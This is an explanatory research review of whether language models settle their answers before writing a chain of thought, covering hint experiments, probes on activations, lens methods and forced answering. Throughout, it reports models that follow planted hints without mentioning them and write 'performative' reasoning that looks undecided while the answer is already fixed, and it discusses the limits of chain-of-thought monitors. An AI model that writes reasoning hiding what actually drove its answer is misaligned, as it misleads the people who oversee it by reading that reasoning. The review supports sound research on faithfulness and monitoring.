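# Probing whether faithfulness-trained models compute their answers before the chain of thought

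## Reasoning that follows the answer, and training meant to prevent it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can write out its working before it answers a question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It often makes answers to hard questions more accurate. It also looks like an explanation, so people who supervise these models have begun to read it for errors and signs of bad intent. That only helps if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and sometimes it may not. A model can compute an answer first and then write reasoning that justifies it. Several research groups now train models to write reasoning that more accurately reflects how they reach their answers. It is much less clear whether this training changes the computation inside the model or only the text it writes.

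*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a yes/no question about whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. A model that has to think step by step might write that Mbappé is a footballer and that going in studs up is a way of tackling in football, and then correctly answer yes.

The model could have produced those words in two ways. In the first, it has no answer when it starts to write. It writes down the player's sport, then the sport that the phrase belongs to, and derives the yes from those two sentences. In the second, it has already matched the name with the phrase by the end of the question, so it has the yes before the reasoning starts and writes the two sentences because they support that answer well. The text is identical and true in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't show which one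 happened.

Reasoning is *faithful* to the degree that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", wording that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) take from an earlier paper by Jacovi and Goldberg in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reasoning is *post-hoc* if the model writes it after determining its answer internally. Unfaithful and post-hoc reasoning overlap, but Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be accurate, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc, since the model might hide information in its choice of words.

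Unfaithfulness isn't always a fault, either. Cox and colleagues imagine a model that can already answer an easy question correctly and is given reasoning that contains a mistake. The model can ignore the reasoning and give the right answer, or follow it to the wrong one. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though it is unfaithful by the definition above.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reduces the contrast to three expressions: a question e₁, a written step e₂ and a solution e₃. The model's e₃ depends only on e₂ in perfect step-by-step reasoning, and only on e₁ in perfect "skip-step" reasoning. Real models can fall anywhere between the two. Editing e₂ so that it no longer fits e₁ shows which expression the solution follows.

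### Where an early answer would be

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and those at earlier positions, then adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One trip through the stack is called a *forward pass*. A model can answer an easy question in a single forward pass, without writing anything first.

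In this design, the vector at a given position can depend only on the tokens up to that point. In the prompts that Cox and colleagues use, the last token before the reasoning is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the model has processed the whole question but written none of its reasoning. If a researcher can read the answer from the model's activations there (the values in these vectors while the model runs), it is an *early answer* and cannot have come from the reasoning.

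The same design lets the model attend to the question as well as the reasoning when it writes its answer, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning.

Models vary a lot in how much they can work out in one pass. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compares eleven models' accuracy on small puzzles with and without written reasoning. Most of the models needed the reasoning for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from it. The range of questions that models can answer without a chain of thought is also growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that better base models and some changes of architecture improve this ability.

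### The tests that raised the question

The early evidence came from behaviour alone. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning looks post-hoc.

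In a companion test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. One problem states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the text.

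They summarised each test as an "area over the curve". A value of 0 means that the answer stays the same wherever they cut or corrupt the reasoning; higher values mean that it changes more often. Four of the eight benchmarks give an idea of the spread:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
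| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the school-science benchmarks. How much the answer depends on the reasoning is separate from how much the reasoning helps. On LogiQA, reasoning barely improved the model's accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other benchmark except AQuA. Model size also had an effect. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

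The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues toward a particular answer in the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and models then argued for (A) on a new question without mentioning the pattern. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. Asked about oil spills, the model reasoned that they typically reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt included a cue toward a different option, it argued that oil breaks down and increases those nutrients. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 responses that agreed with a planted cue, and for most types of cue, none of the responses mentioned it.

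Later researchers call such a cue a *hint*, and call mentioning it in the reasoning *verbalization*. In 2025 a team at Anthropic tested hints on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found much higher rates. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints of the form "you chose this answer in an earlier conversation" least often (35.5%) and an illicitly obtained answer key most often (79.4%).

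Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so 70% is a rough figure for fairly blunt hints.

Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including closed ones. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance. The rate at which they did so silently exceeded chance by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, the lowest, and by 38 for GPT-5.5, the highest. When following the hint required a real calculation, silent following fell to near chance for most models, perhaps because they could not do the calculation without writing it down. The experiment can't rule out that they were just less inclined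 to act on a hint once they had to reason about it.

### What behaviour leaves open

None of these tests can show when an answer formed. If a model gives the same answer after someone removes its reasoning, it can answer directly, but it may not have had the answer at the colon in the original run. Cutting the text and demanding an answer starts a new computation, at a new position and under an instruction to answer now, and the model may compute the direct answer only when asked for it.

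The reverse inference also fails. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, where models gained little from reasoning, more than half of the answers flipped for every model. An observer who sees only the outputs can't distinguish an early answer that later text overrides from the absence of an early answer.

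Hint tests can't show when the hint affected the answer. They compare a run with the hint to a run without it, and a difference shows only that the hint mattered. The hint could have fixed the answer at the outset or shifted the argument a little at every sentence. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint is also ambiguous. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the omission may make the account incomplete without making it unfaithful, since a short text has to compress a great deal of computation. Many of the chains of thought that fail the hint test, more than half in some models, pass other tests of faithfulness.

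Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to see the model's real internal process. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) identifies the same limitation in the behavioural studies it reviews, none of which examined internal representations. Finding out when an answer forms requires tools that work on the activations. One such tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to predict the final answer from the residual stream at the colon.

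### Two families of training

Some methods try to make the answer depend on the reasoning. *CASE* (2026) represents this goal as a chain, Z → X → Y, in which the question Z affects the answer Y only through the reasoning X. Ordinary models also have a direct path from Z to Y. To weaken that path, researchers typically alter the reasoning and train the model to change its answer in response. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, measures how far the probability of the original answer falls, and trains on the cases where it fell appreciably. *CASE* also blocks attention from the question to the answer while the model runs. By their own standard, these methods succeed when edits to the reasoning change the answer more than they did before.

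Other methods target hints in the prompt. Chua and colleagues teach a model to ignore hints by training it to write the same reasoning with a hint as it wrote without one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead teach a model to disclose the hint. They reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would have answered without the hint. They say the trained model may keep deferring to a "Stanford professor" in the prompt, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. A model can meet either aim without forming its answer any later than before.

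### What training could do to an early answer

Suppose that, before training, the model had already computed the yes about Mbappé by the colon. Training might change only the text. The model would still compute the yes and answer from it as before, but it would have learned to write different reasoning, with more steps that look necessary or a sentence crediting the professor. That sentence might well be true, but *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that a model may start to cite a hint that played no part in its computation. That work involved no training and instead used steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised acknowledgement of hints from 47% to 54% while use of the hints stayed at about 70%, so what a model reports can evidently change without a change in what it uses.

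Training may instead leave the early answer in place but reduce its influence. The yes is still readable at the colon, but the model relies more on its written reasoning when it gets to the final answer. An early answer can affect the final answer directly, or it can shape the reasoning that leads to the final answer. Training that ties answers to reasoning weakens the direct effect but may leave the indirect one intact. A model could write two sentences *because* it already has a yes, then base its final answer on them. Its reasoning would still be post-hoc, even though it would do well on the truncation and added-mistake tests.

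The most thorough change would be for the model to stop computing the early answer and reach a yes only by writing out its reasoning. This seems hard to achieve on easy questions, because the model needs to connect Mbappé with football to write even its first sentence. Training against hints could also produce a change that only looks similar, in which the model still computes an answer just as early, but it is the option the model would have chosen without the hint instead of the hinted one.

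These outcomes should produce different measurements. If training has changed only the text, a probe at the colon should predict the final answer as well as before, and interventions on the early answer should affect the final one as much as before. If the early answer has less influence on the final one, the probe should still work but the interventions should have less effect. If the model has stopped computing an early answer, the probe's accuracy should fall toward chance, and the model may also get worse at answering directly.

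## Reading the final answer before the first reasoning token

Cox and colleagues build a probe for an early answer using only averages of the model's activations. They give a model 500 training questions and record the residual stream at the colon for each one. The model then writes its reasoning and answers as usual, and they sort the recorded vectors into two groups by whether its final answer was yes or no. They ignore whether the answer was correct because the probe is meant to predict what the model will answer.

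Call the vectors for the n training questions that ended in yes x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. (The model has one such vector at every layer, and the researchers repeat the procedure for each layer separately.) Their average is

μ_yes = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and μ_no is the same average for the questions that ended in no. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Researchers call this a *difference-of-means probe*. The vector w points from the typical no toward the typical yes. To score a new question with vector x, they take the cosine of the angle between x and w:

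s = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The dot product x · w multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the vector points more toward yes.

Real residual-stream vectors have more than a thousand entries, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that two training questions ended in yes, with vectors (4, 0) and (2, 2), and two ended in no, with vectors (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so w = (2, −1). Four new questions then score as follows:

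| Vector at the colon | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | yes | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0.32 |
| (4, 2) | no | 0.60 |
| (1, 4) | no | −0.22 |

A good probe gives higher scores to the questions whose final answer is yes. The AUC is the share of all yes–no pairs in which the yes question has the higher score. Here the scores are in the right order for three of the four pairs, all except (1, 1) against (4, 2), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would reach 1. The AUC requires no cutoff between yes and no, but it only describes a ranking, so a value of 0.75 doesn't mean that the model had an early answer to three questions in four.

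The same vector w also works as a steering vector. Adding it to the activations often flips the final answer, but the latest version of the paper leaves open whether it does this by changing an early decision.

### Results on four yes/no tasks

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, which means models trained to follow requests but not to reason at length: two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The largest has 9 billion parameters, so all five are small by current standards. Every task came down to yes or no:

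- Sports Understanding is the source of the Mbappé question.
- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence mixes up historical periods, such as one in which Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.
- Social Chemistry asks whether an action, such as keeping things clean, is appropriate.
- Logical Deduction gives two clues about the order of three objects and asks whether a statement like "The black book is the leftmost" fits them.

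Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. The researchers shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter. They computed the AUC on 500 test questions per task and reported the best layer. Choosing the best layer on the test questions inflates the reported AUC, though probably not by much with 500 questions.

In the table below, each cell gives the AUC and then, in brackets, the model's accuracy (in %) without reasoning and with it.

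| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (73 → 77) | 0.996 (79 → 81) | 0.924 (67 → 76) | 0.688 (62 → 62) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (87 → 88) | 0.996 (90 → 89) | 0.956 (78 → 89) | 0.878 (65 → 90) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (78 → 67) | 0.993 (86 → 85) | 0.808 (66 → 74) | 0.707 (64 → 68) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (79 → 79) | 0.998 (88 → 87) | 0.903 (70 → 81) | 0.690 (72 → 83) |
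| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (75 → 87) | 0.998 (87 → 86) | 0.961 (80 → 87) | 0.778 (78 → 89) |

Fourteen of the twenty AUCs are above 0.9. On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry the probes are close to perfect, so the activations at the colon already predict nearly every final answer. Logical Deduction is the clear exception, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88. It is also the task where, on average, the models do worst without reasoning and gain most from it. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers during the chain of thought. That makes sense for a puzzle where the model has to combine two clues before it can judge the statement.

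They also say that, in general, the more reasoning helps on a task, the worse the probe does. I think their numbers support a slightly different rule. Averaged over the five models, reasoning adds almost the same amount on Logical Deduction (9.7 percentage points) as on Sports Understanding (9.4), but the average AUCs are 0.75 and 0.91. Within Logical Deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and has the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the worst.

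Gemma 2 2B gets 62% of the puzzles right with or without reasoning, which isn't far above a coin toss. It seems to have no good way of solving them, so there is little for a probe to find at the colon. The models also picked each token partly at random, so when a model is unsure, its final answer may depend on chance differences in wording after the colon. Whether the model can reach a stable answer from the question alone therefore matters more than how much it benefits from reasoning.

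Accuracy without reasoning is only a rough guide to whether a model has computed its final answer before it starts reasoning. On Anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B is right 75% of the time without reasoning and 87% with it, so its direct answer must differ from its final answer on at least 12% of the questions. Yet the probe separates its final answers almost perfectly. The researchers removed the reasoning from the worked examples when they asked for a direct answer, so the two measurements use different prompts. Examples that include reasoning may help the model compute a better answer by the time it reaches the colon. The probe might also be detecting a property of the question that correlates with the answer, and ruling that out takes separate controls.

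### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

Cox and colleagues ran their removal and wrong-reasoning tests on 50 questions per model and task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The removal test left only an ellipsis and the words "So, the best answer is:" for the model to complete. In the wrong-reasoning test, they had GPT-5 edit the model's own reasoning as little as possible to make it imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover all five models.

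| Task | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The tests differ because removing the reasoning takes away evidence but leaves nothing in the text that contradicts what the model can compute from the question, whereas wrong reasoning adds evidence for a different answer. The result then depends on whether the question or the text has more influence. On Anachronisms, the model usually follows the text, even though the probes there are nearly perfect. A few misleading words can therefore change an answer that was already readable at the colon. This conflict probably arises less often in ordinary use, since the model writes the reasoning itself and may write it to fit the early answer.

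The removal results for Logical Deduction are harder to reconcile with the probe results. If the models work out these answers in their reasoning, removing it should change many of them, but it changed none of the 50 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B. For the 3B model, the accuracy figures imply that at least 13% of its correct answers depended on reasoning. Cox and colleagues don't compare the two results directly, because one is a rate of changed answers and the other an accuracy. They note that the removal test is probably easier than answering directly, since it keeps the reasoning in the worked examples. The model also gets several more forward passes while it processes the ellipsis and the words after it, which it could use to solve the puzzle.

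### Multi-step arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the researcher knows which intermediate results a solution needs. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model copies the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and finishes with A = 6. Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two. The five levels of problems require one to three steps, and one level adds an equation that the model doesn't need. The models solve nearly all the problems when they write out the steps.

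Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position. Each probe multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and picks the digit with the highest value:

predicted digit = the largest entry of Wh + b

They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000. For each variable, they took the best accuracy that any probe reached at any position before the reasoning began. With ten possible digits, guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

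In the April 2025 version, the probes' accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning began fell with the number of steps needed to compute a value. They read one-step values with at least 99% accuracy, two-step values with 46% to 55%, and the only three-step value with 25%. Once the model was writing its reasoning, the probes reached 100% on every value that the solution required. The researchers concluded that models solve one-step parts before they start to write and do the rest as they go. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern.

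The version published in 2026 reaches a different conclusion: the models haven't derived an answer when they finish reading the problem, and they compute even the partial answers while writing. The figures for the example above fell sharply:

| Value | Steps needed | Accuracy before the reasoning, 2025 version | Accuracy before the reasoning, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (partial answer) | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
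| A (final answer) | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% |

The most likely reason is that the 2026 version uses no equation in both training and testing, while the earlier version only ruled out duplicates of whole problems. There are 110 ways to add or subtract two digits and get a single digit, so a training set of 10,000 problems must have included almost all of them. A probe could then have learned that "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the model had never added the numbers. Still, 50.5% is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about B before the reasoning starts, though not a finished result that a probe can reliably read.

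In the 2025 version, Kudo and colleagues also ran a causal test. They copied activations from a run with a different value of B into the run they were studying, and the final answer changed to match in all 2,000 problems. But when they forced the model to write out the steps for the original B, the answer followed the written steps every time, so the copied activations affected the answer only through the text. Those activations may have contained the changed digit from the question rather than the sum, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model had solved for B early.

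When the model had to answer without written steps, it was still right 77.8% of the time, even though probes could hardly read the answer beforehand. It can evidently do much of this arithmetic internally, but it seems to do so only when it has to produce a digit. Answering correctly without written steps therefore doesn't prove that the model computed the answer early.

### Which questions have early answers

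The two studies don't contradict each other. Their figures aren't on the same scale, because a slight lean toward yes or no can give a high AUC, whereas Kudo's probes have to predict the exact digit. The tasks also differ in how much a model has to work out while reading. It can read "A = 1 + B" without working out A, but to make sense of "Mbappé went in studs up", it probably has to connect the player with his sport, which gives it much of the answer. Consistent with this, the words that Cox's probe direction favours are often general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels.

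Larger reasoning models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. They used a probe that combines activations from many tokens, after linear probes on single tokens had performed near chance. The probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, but on GPQA-Diamond it started around chance and improved gradually. These readings begin inside the reasoning rather than at the last token before it, but they fit the same explanation.

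A question can also be easy for one model and hard for another. When Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe for the smallest version (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance, while the probe for the full model (671 billion) quickly reached high accuracy. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved much alike, so the trend isn't smooth. If it continues, newer models should have early answers to more questions because they can do more in a single pass.

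Training a model to reason at length may instead reduce how much it decides before it starts writing. Cox and colleagues repeated their probe on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, and found considerably lower AUCs than for the five instruction-tuned models on every task except Anachronisms, where the AUC stayed above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models decide more of the answer in their written reasoning. This remains a guess, because they tested only one reasoning model, which also differs from the others in size and design. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared reasoning levels within a single model family, GPT-OSS. Its probes used activations from before the model began to write, and they became worse at predicting the model's success rate at each higher reasoning level. They predicted success rather than the answer itself, but the result suggests that the starting activations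 determine less of the outcome when the model goes on to reason more.

Some decisions, such as whether to call an external tool, need hardly any calculation. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could decode this decision in reasoning models with very high confidence before the model acted on it, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens.

An early answer can also be wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and long reasoning rarely corrected it. To check for the mistake internally, Jo used a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. At the start of the response, its answer was "walk" in 6 of 16 runs that ended with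 a recommendation to walk, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. That is too few runs to establish an early answer, though the result fits the idea that a model can use a quick association instead of solving the problem.

Probes can also read parts of a solution long before the model can use them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in arithmetic with carries, linear probes read the carries more accurately in the prompt than in the reasoning. But when asked for the answer at successive points in the reasoning, the models usually became reliably correct only near the end.

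So a model is likely to have an early answer when it can recognise, recall or judge the answer as it reads, and unlikely to have one when it needs intermediate results that it normally writes down. This limits which tasks can show an effect of faithfulness training. Anachronisms could show a large drop, because the probe's score starts near 1. Kudo's two-step problems are less useful because there is barely an early answer to remove, so a low score after training would differ little from the score before it.

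## Tracking the answer as the reasoning is written

A probe at the colon gives one reading per question. If researchers repeat the measurement while the model writes, they can see whether the answer was there from the start, appeared at a particular step, or changed along the way. They can do this by converting the activations at a single position into words, by interrupting the reasoning and asking for an answer, or by training a probe on all the tokens so far.

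### Turning activations into words

If h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the update that the layer adds, then

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher a token's score, the likelier it is to come next. The *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies this last stage to h_ℓ directly:

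LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the logit lens's predictions move fairly steadily toward the model's output from one layer to the next. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works much less well on other models. It skips the later layers, which amounts to assuming that their updates are zero, but these updates may have a large average that the output stage relies on. Layers also encode the same information in different ways. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens whatever the context. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of a 160-million-parameter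 model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector approximates the average of the missing updates, and the matrix translates the layer's encoding into that of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues train both to reproduce the model's own output rather than correct answers, so the training does little to make the lens learn anything that the model doesn't use. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A study of faithfulness training might therefore be able to use the same lens on the model before and after that training.

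A more basic limitation of both lenses for this purpose is that they estimate the *next* token. At the colon, the next token is the first word of the reasoning, so a model could have computed the answer "yes" without "yes" appearing in the lens. Later in the text, a reading of "B" may only mean that the model is about to mention option B.

Cox and colleagues applied the output matrix to their probe direction instead of an activation, to see which words score highest for that direction. On the anachronism task, "impossible" was among the top five tokens for three of the five models. On the task about appropriate behaviour, the direction for "no" gave words such as "unacceptable", "inappropriate" and "violates" in the Qwen models. They infer that the probes pick up a general judgement about the sentence, from which the answer follows.

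The lists are noisy, however, even though the researchers removed all tokens with non-alphabetical characters. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, where the probe separated yes from no almost perfectly, the top five tokens were "alic", "fold", "atatype", "abouts" and "unami". The interpretation is plausible for some of the models, but it doesn't explain this probe, which is one of the best.

### Interrupting the reasoning

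*Forced answering* is the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues with a finer measurement. After each cut, the researcher adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the probability of every option, not just the model's answer. The probabilities after successive steps form a curve. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, define it for a prompt P, reasoning steps r₁, r₂ and so on, and the answer A that the model eventually gives:

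c_i = probability of A, given P and r₁, …, r_i

The first value, c₀, is the probability of that answer with no reasoning at all.

Suppose a shop sells three pens for £2, and a model has to work out the price of twelve pens with a 25% discount. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Text | £4 | £6 | £8 | £9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | The shop sells the pens in threes. | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
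| 2 | Twelve pens make four sets. | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Four sets cost £8. | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 4 | The discount takes off £2. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | So the price is £6. | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Check: three quarters of 8 is 6. | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model initially assigns the highest probability to £8, the price before the discount, and this probability rises up to step 3. At step 4, one step before the text states the answer, the probability of £6 jumps from 0.25 to 0.95, and the last two steps hardly change it. If the model had already worked out £6 by the end of the question, the probability of £6 would have been high from the start.

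Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured such curves for eight models, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions where reasoning tends to help little. Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, and their curves were mostly flat. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning changed their answer in 24% of cases. *Distilled* models, which had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, changed their answer in 65% of cases, and the probability of the final answer often rose sharply near the end. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Probe*, also tracked confidence step by step and found that reasoning was unnecessary for many questions, particularly those that take few steps to solve.

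The same technique works on tool calls. *SPORK* (2026) interrupted Qwen3-32B on 118 questions that required an external tool. At the start of the reasoning, the model produced the exact arguments of its eventual call only 7.6% of the time. This rose to 61.0% once it had written 80% of the reasoning and to 97.5% at the end. Whether the model will call a tool may be readable very early, as Esakkiraja and colleagues found, but it apparently needs more reasoning to determine the arguments.

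Forced answering has the same weakness as the truncation test, because the model may compute the answer only when asked. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the phrase used to force an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

The model also doesn't need to follow the argument. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) shuffled the sentences of finished reasoning and found that models answered almost as accurately as with the original order. Shuffling the individual words reduced accuracy much more. So a rise in the curve shows that the text now contains enough for the model to produce the answer, but not necessarily that the model has just derived it.

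### Pooling over the tokens so far

An *attention probe* leaves the reasoning alone and reads the activations of every token up to the current position. In its simplest form, it scores each token's vector h_j with a learned vector q, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

z = Σ_j a_j h_j

A classifier then predicts the final answer from z. The weights let the probe rely mainly on the few tokens where the answer is readable, wherever they occur. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on openings of random length from DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, the benchmark that mostly requires recall. Averaged over all positions, the attention probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy. A linear probe on single tokens reached 32%, where chance was about 28%.

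On these questions, the probe beat chance while the model was still reading the question. Its accuracy rose more slowly on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. This does not seem to be because the researchers had trained it only on MMLU-Redux, since further training on 19 of the science questions made almost no difference. Forced answering, which needs no training, also showed the gradual rise.

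Boppana and colleagues then compared these internal readings with the text by giving the reasoning so far to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking which answer the first model was heading for. On MMLU-Redux, this *monitor* lagged far behind the probe at first. In one case, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the final answer more than 90% confidence from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning *performative* because the text presents the question as open when the activations already strongly indicate one answer.

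Performativity is measured as the difference between the rates at which the monitor's and the probe's accuracy change over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions. Some of the gap between monitor and probe probably arises because the monitor was instructed to return "N/A" rather than guess too early.

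### Backtracking and early exit

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "actually, that's wrong", which would be particularly misleading if they were internally certain at the time. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 R1 responses in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These responses contained 0.020 turning points (backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations) per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio.

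According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but these figures show only about a twofold difference. The timing is also inconsistent. In R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, turning points were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended heavily on the window length and the threshold for a large shift. In some individual cases, the two do happen together. On a question about Python 3, R1's reasoning first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, then identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's reading changed at about the same point. In general, though, a "wait" in the reasoning is weak evidence that the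 internal answer is changing at that point.

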